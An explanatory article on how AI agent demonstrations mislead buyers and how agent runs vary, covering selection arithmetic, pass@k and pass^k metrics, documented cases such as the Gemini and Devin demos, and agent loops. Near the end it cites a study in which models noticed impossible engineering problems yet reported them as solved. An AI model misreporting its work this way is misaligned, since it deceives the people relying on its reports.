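# How AI agents behave beyond the demonstration: variation between runs, rare failures and checks before purchase

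## What does a demonstration show about an agent, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it treats the task as finished or the software running it stops it. Companies sell agents that write code, answer customers and make purchases, and they usually introduce them with a demonstration, which may be an edited video or a live performance. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so a demonstration shows only one of many possible outcomes. What a buyer can conclude from that outcome depends on how the presenter obtained it.

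In an invented example, a retailer receives 50,000 refund requests a month and is considering buying an agent to handle them. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks whether the retailer has already refunded the customer, sends the money and writes a reply. Each request the agent makes to another program, such as looking up the order, is a *tool call*. The payment also has a *side effect*, meaning that it changes something outside the agent, and the money does not come back if the agent corrects itself a step later. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules, is the *scaffold*. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently because their scaffolds differ.

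A *run* is one execution of the agent on one task, from request to stop, and a *trace* is the step-by-step record of a run (many papers call it a trajectory). The agent's *run distribution* is all the runs it could produce under given conditions of use, each with its probability. For the broken lamp, most runs might end in one correct refund, some in the agent politely refusing a valid claim, and a very few in the agent paying the customer twice. The retailer would be buying 50,000 runs a month from this distribution, but it sees only one in the meeting room.

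### What changes from one run to the next

Requests in a demonstration are clearer and more complete than those from real customers. A presenter asks for a refund in one sentence and supplies the order number, whereas a customer might forget the number or complain about two parcels at once. Suman Debnath of the computing company Crusoe, interviewed by Chaney (2026) in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, contrasts a typical demonstration request, a meeting at 3 p.m., with a more realistic one, a meeting next week but not on Tuesday. For the second, an agent has to resolve time zones and compare several calendars. An agent can also fail when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, count it as a fault if an agent can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end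 my plan".

The tools and the data behind them also change. The payment service may time out or send back a garbled reply, and the order database may return its columns in a different order after an update. Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent tolerates faults separately from how well it tolerates harmless changes in format. This seems right, because an agent that recovers from a timeout may still mishandle dates written in a new format.

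The model's output also varies by chance. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so two runs with the same request and data can differ. Switching off the random draw does not remove all of the variation, because small differences in the computer's rounding can change which of two close candidates the model picks. The agent's loop then magnifies the difference, because a slightly different first search returns different results, and the model's next action depends on those results. Debnath gives a rough calculation of how errors build up. If each step goes wrong 10% of the time, a seven-step task comes out right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches one, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that checks its own work.

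Finally, the seller can change the product after the demonstration without changing its name. A new model, or one reworded instruction in the scaffold, changes the distribution of runs the buyer gets.

The final result doesn't show all of this variation. Suppose one run of the refund agent checks the payment history before sending the money and another skips the check. If the customer is owed a refund, both runs send the correct amount, and an audience that sees only the result can't tell them apart. If the customer has already had a refund, the run that skips the check pays a second time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score consistency of outcome, path and cost separately. A later section gives measurements.

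### The presenter's four choices

A presenter chooses the task, the environment and the run to show, and decides what to cut and where to step in by hand.

The simplest way to make a demonstration look better is to choose the run. A presenter can try the refund agent ten times in private and show an attempt that went well, but this removes only the failures that the presenter notices. In *Demo Is Not Deployment*, the blogger petermccannstrain recalls Google's February 2023 promotional clip for its chatbot Bard, in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system. Google could have picked another answer. Its parent company, Alphabet, had lost roughly $100 billion in market value by the close of trading.

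The choice of task can affect a demonstration's result more than the choice of run, because an agent may succeed every time on one kind of request and never on another. The retailer's 50,000 requests include easy refunds, such as one for a broken lamp with a photograph, a receipt and ten days left in the return period. They also include hard ones, such as a refund for a customer who bought two lamps with a discount code, paid with a card that has since expired and returned one of the lamps.

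An agent's environment is everything it encounters while it works. In a demonstration, the test database is usually clean and every service responds. What the presenter puts into the environment beforehand can matter as much as the model. petermccannstrain cites a result from TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which agents plan trips under constraints such as a budget. GPT-4 Turbo produced an acceptable plan in 0.6% of cases when it had to gather the information through tools, and in 4.4% when testers supplied it at the start. Both rates are poor and long out of date, but they differ sevenfold for the same model.

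Editing and help range from cutting the waiting time out of a video to having a person finish the job out of sight. Cognition measured the effect of one kind of help on its coding agent, Devin. In its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of real software problems. When the testers also gave it the automated tests later used to check its answers, it resolved 23% of 100 sampled problems. Cognition said that this higher figure should not be compared with other results on the benchmark. A viewer who saw only a successful recording from the assisted trial could not tell which of the two rates applied.

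These choices affect how strong the result is as evidence, and the audience can rarely see which ones the presenter made. None of them is dishonest in itself. A presenter has to pick a task, and it is reasonable to edit out the time an agent spends waiting for a web page to load.

### The arithmetic of selection

For the choice of run, the loss of evidence is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that the agent succeeds on a single attempt, and let the presenter make *k* attempts and show a success if there is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of having something to show is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. (Researchers call this quantity pass@k when they average it over tasks.)

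| Agent's true success rate | Success to show after 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |

A presenter who makes ten attempts will almost certainly get at least one clean run from an agent that fails seven times out of ten. Even with an agent that fails nineteen times out of twenty, the chance is 40%.

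A retailer thinks a refund agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 95% or 50%, and then sees it succeed once in a demonstration. If the presenter made only one attempt and would have shown the result either way, that success was 1.9 times as probable with the better agent as with the worse one (0.95 divided by 0.50). The retailer's confidence that it has the better agent should rise from 50% to about 66%. If the presenter chose the success from ten attempts, the ratio falls to 1.001, because either agent would almost always succeed at least once, and the retailer's confidence should stay at about 50%. If the retailer does not know how many attempts there were, its confidence should fall between these two figures, and probably closer to 50% if the demonstration is a recording.

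A failure is stronger evidence than a success. One unselected failure is ten times as probable with the 50% agent as with the 95% agent (0.50 divided by 0.05). This supports one of petermccannstrain's arguments in defence of demonstrations, that a failed one is a good reason not to buy, because a seller who cannot produce a clean run with familiar data on a chosen task is unlikely to manage a real deployment.

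A demonstration is even weaker evidence about rare, expensive mistakes than about the ordinary success rates discussed above. Suppose one agent pays twice in one run out of 1,000 and another in one run out of 100,000. At 50,000 requests a month, the retailer would make about 50 duplicate payments a month with the worse agent and one every two months with the better. Even if the presenter selected nothing, a single run without a duplicate payment would favour the better agent by only 1.001 to 1.

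### Documented cases

In its December 2023 video of the Gemini model, Google chose the environment, edited the footage and helped the model. Gemini was answering questions about what it saw rather than working in a loop as an agent does, but the presenter's choices are the same. The video shows a person talking, drawing and performing tricks while the model seems to reply aloud in real time. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google confirmed that staff had shown the model still images from the footage and typed their prompts. The model also seems to invent a geography game when the presenter puts down a map, but staff had typed in the rules, along with one example of a wrong guess and one of a right guess.

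Google had published most of this itself on the day of the launch. Chen (2023), in *How it's Made*, printed prompts behind the video and explained the trick with a ball under three cups. The staff first described the positions of the cups in words, then worked through two swaps with the correct answers, and only then asked the model about a swap it had not seen. Chen added that the model "won't always get this challenge right", but viewers of the video did not learn that some runs fail. A Google vice president, Sissie Hsiao, later defended the video as "completely real" in an interview with Fortune (2023), saying that the prompts and responses were genuine and the editors had only shortened parts. That defence fits the answers better than the questions, because the request about the map that viewers heard was not the one the model had received.

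When Cognition launched Devin in March 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented seven successes, including a repaired bug in a mathematics library and a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork, but did not say how many tasks the company had tried to get them. The same page also gave a success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems from open-source software projects that uses automated tests to judge each repair. Devin resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of the problems. Cognition's technical report gives the count as 79 out of 570, with a limit of 45 minutes and no human input during the run. An earlier system working without help had resolved 1.96%, so this was real progress, but Devin still failed on about six in seven problems. At that rate, a presenter who tries twenty different tasks has about a 95% chance of getting at least one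 success to film.

Critics soon found problems with the Upwork video, which 80 Level summarised in *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* (2024). The client had asked for instructions on running a set of models on a rented Amazon server, but Cognition had given Devin only the first sentence of the post, which did not include that request. A search term visible on the screen suggested that the company had looked for a suitable job. The error that Devin found and fixed was in a file that Devin had written.

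A team at Answer.AI, an AI research company, then used the product for a month on its own work and published every result in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of 20 tasks, 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive. The team found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would succeed. Devin spent more than a day on one task that turned out to be impossible because the hosting service did not support what the team wanted.

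The agent succeeded at the team's first two tasks, which were moving data from a notes application into a spreadsheet and tracking the past positions of planets, but at only one of the next eighteen. If the tasks had come in random order, the chance of the first two both succeeding would have been under 2%, so the team may have started with tasks that suited the agent, as most people do with a new tool. A buyer running its own trial can get a favourable result in the same way, even if the seller has no part in choosing the tasks.

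An engineer at another company, Liquid AI, reported a similar result in *Testing Devin* (2024), with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, for $212. Judging by these two trials, the 13.86% on the launch page seems to have been a far better forecast of customers' experience than the seven videos above it. The closeness is partly luck, since the tasks were different and the samples small. The trials also don't settle whether the product was worth having. Four months later, the same engineer reported in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) having kept the subscription and learned to expect Devin to do 30–50% of a job. These reports describe earlier versions of the product, as Cognition released Devin 2.2 in February 2026.

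A demonstration may also come without a version that outsiders can run and compare with it, as happened in January 2026. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, announced that hundreds of agents working together for close to a week had written a web browser of more than a million lines, and published a video of it along with the code. Two days later, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to build the browser from that code had stopped with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had not said which version the video showed. The company's claims were fairly modest, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) noted in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. The programmer Simon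 Willison soon tried the browser himself and published screenshots, as he mentions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), his interview with its engineer.

In an extreme case, hidden human help led to a fraud charge. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the indictment of Albert Saniger, founder of a shopping app called nate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app used AI to complete all but a few awkward purchases, while hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand and the true automation rate was effectively zero. The announcement emphasized that he was presumed innocent. According to the indictment, the company had a dashboard showing its automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it, saying the data was a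 trade secret. This matters to buyers because a vendor may already have a record of how much of the work is automated.

### What each kind of demonstration can support

A genuine success proves that the result is possible, even if the presenter selected it carefully. The Decoder's *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach to demonstrating Gemini's multimodal capabilities* (2023) sharply criticized the Gemini video but acknowledged that the underlying capabilities existed. An agent that succeeds three times in ten may be well worth having if a person can easily check its answers and throw the bad ones away. A programmer who reviews each proposed change before accepting it is roughly in that position. The retailer cannot discard the refund agent's bad runs in this way, because they send money.

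An edited video provides the least evidence about an agent. It shows that somebody obtained the results on screen, but viewers have to guess under what conditions, and if the editing hid human help, the agent may not have produced those results itself. Publishing the prompts, as Google did, helps somewhat, because readers can then see how much of the work the staff did. A full trace would help more, since it would show whether the refund agent checked the payment history or was just lucky.

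A result that others can reproduce is stronger evidence still. After criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, and produced a small browser of 20,000 lines. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) downloaded the finished program and opened his own website with it, so nobody had to rely on a video. His test confirmed that the product worked, but a skilled person had steered the agent throughout. It did not show how often an agent working alone, or one directed by a less skilled person, would get as far.

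A live demonstration on the presenter's own task rules out most editing, and if the audience would have seen a failure, it also rules out privately picking a good run. The presenter could still have rehearsed that exact task. To rule that out, the buyer has to bring the task, preferably one the presenter has not seen. The retailer might open last month's requests, draw one at random and ask the seller to run it on the spot. petermccannstrain suggests checking whether a demonstration's input is raw or tidied, whether its data is as stale as real data, whether any tool fails during the run, and whether the request comes at random from a real log. The seller will probably still control the environment, so the retailer should ask how its own would differ.

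One success of this kind favours a 95% agent over a 50% agent by 1.9 to 1, as calculated earlier, and each further success multiplies that ratio by 1.9. If the retailer draws ten requests at random, has the seller run each of them once and counts every result, ten successes favour the 95% agent by about 600 to 1. This test can be done in an afternoon. If none of the ten runs includes a duplicate payment, however, they favour an agent that makes one in every 100,000 runs over an agent that makes one in every 1,000 by only 1.01 to 1.

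## How much do repeated runs of the same agent differ?

Running ten requests once each lets the retailer estimate the agent's average success rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent would handle the same request the same way twice. Testing that requires running one request repeatedly and comparing the results, as researchers have done with agents that write code, serve customers and operate desktop computers. An agent's total score usually changes by only a few percentage points between repetitions, but its result on a single task often switches between success and failure.

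### Three ways to count success

Researchers summarise repeated runs with three numbers, each averaged over the tasks in a test. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where automated tests can pick out one good program among many bad ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to be right every time.

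To estimate these numbers, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*, the estimates are:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For a single task, the pass^k estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The pass@k estimate is the share of groups with at least one success. When *k* is 1, both equal *c*/*n*, the share of runs that succeeded.

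The retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues also use, resembles the refund agent's job. It has 115 tasks in which an agent cancels, returns or exchanges orders while talking to a customer played by another language model. A run succeeds if the order database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received the information they asked for. An agent using GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 test, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The customer wanted the same thing in every attempt at a task, and only the conversation varied. GPT-4o is now out of date, but newer agents show a similar gap.

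Two agents with the same pass@1 can behave very differently. An erratic agent might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while a predictable one always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| Pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |

Either agent would mishandle about 10,000 of the retailer's 50,000 requests a month. But the retailer could find out which requests the predictable agent gets wrong, perhaps those for orders paid with two cards, and send them to staff instead. The erratic agent's failures have no such pattern, and a request it handled correctly in testing could still go wrong the next day.

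Pass^k is easy to misread because it describes one request repeated k times. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, calculate a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and describe it as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. But eight users normally bring eight different requests. If requests arrive at random, the chance that eight in a row go well is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, for both the erratic agent and the predictable agent.

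The 2.2% is also a very noisy estimate. It is C(8, 8) / C(10, 8), or 1/45. If the agent's true success rate on the task is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, but ten runs can produce only four estimates: 100% if all ten succeed, 20% if nine do, 2.2% if eight do, and zero otherwise. These average out to the right answer over many tasks, but on one task only the 20% estimate is close to 16.8%, and it comes up about a quarter of the time. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%, and so with a pass^8 from under 1% to over 60%.

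Agarwal and colleagues at the payment company PayPal also ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of several tasks, with simulated customers of four temperaments. When the agent had to check whether a payment qualified for a refund, it succeeded in 88–94% of runs, depending on the customer, and its pass^8 was between 23% and 50%. Those figures correspond to 14 and 15 successes out of 16, so one additional failure more than halved pass^8. The agent succeeded in every run when it had to complete a payment or withdraw funds to a bank account.

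### 60,000 runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, repeated a standard coding test on a much larger scale. They used SWE-bench Verified, which is 500 problems selected from SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Cognition had reported Devin's score. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in coding; and Devstral-2, a much larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent, which the researchers wrote themselves, and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each pairing ran with the model's random draw on and with it off, which made 12 configurations. Running each configuration ten times on all 500 problems produced 60,000 runs.

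The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the problems across runs with the same setup. If two sellers report scores of 26% and 24%, each from a single run, a buyer has little reason to prefer either.

The closer two agents' scores are, the more repetitions it takes to tell them apart. Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula *n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*Δ*]², where *n* is the number of repetitions per agent, *σ* is the standard deviation of the score between repetitions and *Δ* is the true difference between the agents. With these constants, the test detects a real difference of size *Δ* 80% of the time, and reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. At the study's median *σ* of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of ten points takes one repetition per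 agent, two points takes 9, and one point takes 36. These numbers apply only to the same 500 problems, so a buyer cannot use them to judge how either agent would do on the buyer's own work.

The scaffold affected scores far more than chance did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. A buyer who sees a model's score should ask which scaffold produced it before worrying about a couple of points of variation between runs.

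Results on individual problems varied much more than the totals. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts, it would solve about 16% of the problems every time, 37% only some of the time and 47% not at all. The total stays fairly steady because when the agent fails a problem it solved in another run, it usually solves one it had failed. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a narrower spread, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

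DeepSWE-preview falls between the erratic agent and the predictable one. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, its pass^5 would be about 0.5% and its pass@5 about 88%. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, measures where an agent falls between the two using the intraclass correlation, which would be 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the predictable one. Over three attempts at each task, it was 0.45 for a GPT agent, 0.55 for a Claude agent, 0.66 for a DeepSeek agent and 0.69 for a Gemini agent. So for the GPT agent, chance accounted for slightly more of the variation in results than the choice of task did.

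The 60,000 runs have two weaknesses as evidence about products on sale now. They used open models well behind today's best, and their benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has turned out to be flawed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of the 138 problems examined. The audit also found evidence that leading models had memorised solutions. A faulty test can reject a correct repair because it differs from the expected one, so some of the flips between success and failure may have come from the grading. Memorised solutions, however, would probably make runs look more alike. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but runs also vary on other benchmarks.

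### Why identical requests lead to different runs

A setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each *token*, a word or part of a word. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Runs can still differ at zero because of rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and the order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the time.

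Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended settings, in all six pairings of model and scaffold. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Setting the temperature to zero can also lower an agent's scores, as it did for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, whose average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. The change mainly delayed the point at which two runs first differed, from about the 5th token to about the 56th in that configuration.

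Bjarnason and colleagues also traced how such a difference grew between two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The task was to add a feature to Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The two runs produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the component, and the other planned to check Django's source code. One run's first tool call searched a single file, while the other's searched a whole directory. The run with the narrow search put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file, while the run with the broad search solved the problem.

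A small difference can grow in this way, but most differences in wording probably lead the agent to the same repair through different steps. Runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their length, yet many problems have the same outcome every time.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) went further in removing chance. It tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in desktop programs and web browsers. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. To find out how much of this gap was due to random choices, the researchers ran three smaller models at temperature zero on software designed to give the same result whatever else the server is processing. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to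 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

Even then, all three models solved some tasks in some runs but not others. The rest of the variation presumably came from the computers they were operating, where a window may open a moment later in one run than in another. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%.

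Vague instructions also cause variation, because an agent may interpret them differently from one run to the next. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. Clearer instructions would probably help less in normal use, since the new wording drew on the program that graded the answers. Customers' requests can be vague too. Someone who asks the retailer to "sort out" a broken lamp may want a refund or a new lamp, and an agent that guesses will sometimes guess wrong.

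If an agent stores lessons from earlier tasks, its results also depend on its own history. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that the best and worst of three runs on one group of web tasks differed by as much as 13.2 points. It also found that changing the order of the tasks could make an agent with a memory do worse than the same agent without one. A buyer who tests a newly installed agent of this kind may therefore get different results after a month of use, even if the seller has changed nothing.

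### How errors add up over a long task

Debnath's calculation for a seven-step task, when applied to longer tasks, gives a poor result even if the agent is much more accurate. An agent that is 99% accurate on each step has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right.

If the same agent catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing the task correctly rises to 95%. The length of a task therefore matters less than how many errors the agent fails to notice or cannot undo.

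The evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that the GPT-4o agent did worse on retail tasks that required more database changes, as the simple calculation would predict. In one failed run, the agent was supposed to correct the address on all of a customer's orders but stopped after checking one. But Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven recent models on long coding tasks and found that the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 across models and had little relation to the score. If every step carried the same risk of ruining the task, the models that took more steps should have done much worse. The comparison is only rough, because a model may use its extra steps to check its work.

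Agents also fix more of their mistakes when told that they have failed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed up to five retries after a failure. When the GPT-5 agent was told only that its attempt had failed, its pass^3 rose from 45% to 56%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, it rose to 63%. In both cases the failure was detected by the benchmark's grader, which has the right answer. An agent at work has to find the error itself, and it may not do so even when running the program would reveal the problem, as happened in the Django run that ended with a broken file.

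The refund agent can repair the steps before the payment, for instance by looking up an order again, but not the payment itself.

### Repeated runs of newer agents

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) gives a particularly clear example of a total score that stays steady while its parts vary. AgentLens is a benchmark of everyday programming work from Explyt, a company that makes a coding agent. It pairs each of 16 scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one irritable, for a total of 32 test points. The company ran its agent with the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94, so anyone who looked only at the index would have thought the agent very consistent.

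In the formal checks, however, the agent passed 15 of the 32 tasks in all five runs, failed one in all five, and passed the other 16 in only some runs. Its pass@1 was 72.5%, its pass^5 47% and its pass@5 97%. The company chose a mid-range model because it was likely to show variation, so the typical share of unstable tasks is probably not half. For a buyer, the list of those 16 tasks is the useful result because it shows where the agent needs supervision, which the index does not.

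Better models still vary between runs. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, experienced engineers wrote 100 new change requests for real software projects, and Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven leading models five times on each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but it earned full marks in all five runs on only 9, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether a buyer needs one good result or five, although a difference of six tasks is too small to show that either is more consistent in general. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full marks every time. The models would do better in ordinary use, because the researchers selected tasks that were difficult for current models.

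In two other tests of recent models, overall results were also stable while results on individual tasks varied. In *PLE* (2026), a test of physical engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in three runs with the same scaffold, but its results on individual tasks varied substantially. In *GameAnything* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 developed the same 40 computer games repeatedly. Across two comparable runs, its score for each game had a standard deviation of 7.6 points on average, but it ranked second among the agents both times.

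Three repetitions may be too few to show how much a model varies. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes a test in which models should have rejected 30 problems because they contained contradictions. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in its first three runs. It rejected only 12 in a run from a second round of testing, which began about a day after the first. The researchers could not tell whether the model had always varied this much or whether its provider had changed something between rounds. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot tell these explanations apart either.

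In the same study, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 of one set of valid problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 in all three runs. The difference between the two models had not been clear from a single run.

Narrow jobs can be stable even with older models. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted facts from technical datasheets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in every repetition. A Qwen model got the same verdict each time on only 13 of the 25, because the serving software mishandled its reasoning mode. With that mode switched off, the model scored 25, 24 and 24 out of 25. An agent's instability can therefore come from the software around the model, and a buyer who reports the problem may get a fix.

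### When variation is useful

Some researchers want runs to differ, because an agent that always does the same thing will repeat its failures, while one that varies may find the answer on a later attempt. DeepSWE-preview's score rose from 34.4% with one attempt to 52.9% with five, without further training.

Scientific research is probably the best case for the view that an agent needs to succeed in only one of several runs. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. On one problem, the improvement depended on a non-obvious way of restating the model's training goal, which Claude Opus 4.6 found in two of four runs. If each run has a 50% chance of finding such an idea, four independent runs have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. The failed runs matter little because researchers can test each result and discard the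 bad ones.

Retries help if someone can easily check the results and failed attempts do no harm. The first condition is harder to meet than pass@5 suggests, because the benchmark uses hidden tests to identify successful attempts, and a buyer has no such tests. Suppose an agent succeeds on 34% of attempts at a task, and a checker accepts every good result but also 10% of the bad ones. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted result will be right about 84% of the time. On a harder task, where the agent succeeds on only 5% of attempts, it will be right about a third of the time, because the checker has more bad results to judge and so more chances to accept one by mistake.

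The refund agent fails the second condition if each attempt can send money. The retailer could avoid this by having the agent draft its decision three times without paying anyone, then following the majority. If the only choice is to pay or refuse, this would raise the erratic agent's success rate from 80% to about 90%. The predictable agent would stay at 80%, because it would repeat any mistake in all three drafts.

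## Why do agents repeat actions or fail to stop?

An agent can also repeat itself within a single run. The refund agent might look up the same order five times and get the same answer each time, which wastes a little money but harms nobody. It might send the same refund twice in a run that otherwise looks short and tidy. Or it might keep rewriting its reply to the customer for an hour because nothing makes it stop.

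The lookups are a *loop*, in which the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result, which adds no information. The second refund is a *duplicate side effect*, in which the agent makes the same outside change twice when the retailer wanted it once. The endless rewriting is a *runaway run*, which continues past any useful point because no effective limit stops it. One run can contain all three, but a safeguard against one may not prevent the others. A program that searches traces for identical calls with identical results will find the repeated lookups, but it will miss the second refund, because the payment service issues a new receipt number each time, and the rewriting, because each draft is slightly different.

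### How often agents loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, measured loops by comparing each step of a run with all the earlier ones. Step *t* is a loop if its call and its result both match those of some earlier step *i*:

(call_*t*, result_*t*) = (call_*i*, result_*i*) for some *i* < *t*

Spacing and argument order may differ, but the results must match exactly. The *loop rate* is the share of runs that contain at least one such step.

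The main test used CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming puzzles into tasks an agent solves through a series of tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ran the same search three times and got the same server each time, because it didn't mark that server as visited until later in the run.

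A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks many scaffolds replace the older steps with a summary. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when its full history was available. The loop rate rose to 57.3% when the scaffold summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The runs that looped under the 4,096-token limit contained 6.5 wasted calls on average.

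More capable models loop too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 21.3% with the full history to 34.3% with summaries across all 300 test tasks. On the 139 tasks long enough to need a summary, it rose from 33.1% to 61.9%.

These figures probably overstate what a buyer would see on short jobs. The scaffold summarised Gemini's history after only 1,400 tokens, while commercial agents can usually keep far more. A ten-step refund may never trigger a summary, but a dispute with a month of correspondence might.

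### Why a missing record leads to repetition

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether agents repeat actions because the record of them is missing. They took 300 points from runs in which the scaffold had already summarised the history, each just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. At each point, the model chose an action eight times with the most recent tool call and its result in the history, and eight times without them. It repeated the call in 3.3% of cases with the record and 48.8% without it.

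The two versions differed only in that record, so removing it must have caused the extra repeats. Without the record, the model's input is almost the same as before, so it tends to make the same choice.

The record also seems to have less influence as a run goes on. In a related test at 150 points where the agent had looped, the model repeated an action 4.9% of the time immediately after carrying it out. This rose to 16.5% at the point where the agent had looped, when the record was still present but more history followed it. A note that the agent had only proposed the action made almost no difference. The model chose the action 73.9% of the time with the note, compared with 73.7% when the history ended before it first carried the action out.

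Missing records explain only part of the problem, because an agent may fail to use even a complete log of its actions. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its whole history, and with summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the text. When Chen and colleagues tried summaries that kept an explicit list of past actions, the loop rate was 52.0% to 62.7%, about the same as with an ordinary summary. More selective methods of shortening the history did somewhat better, at 42.7% to 46.7%.

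### Do loops cause failure?

Runs that loop fail more often than runs that do not. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in all six models they compared.

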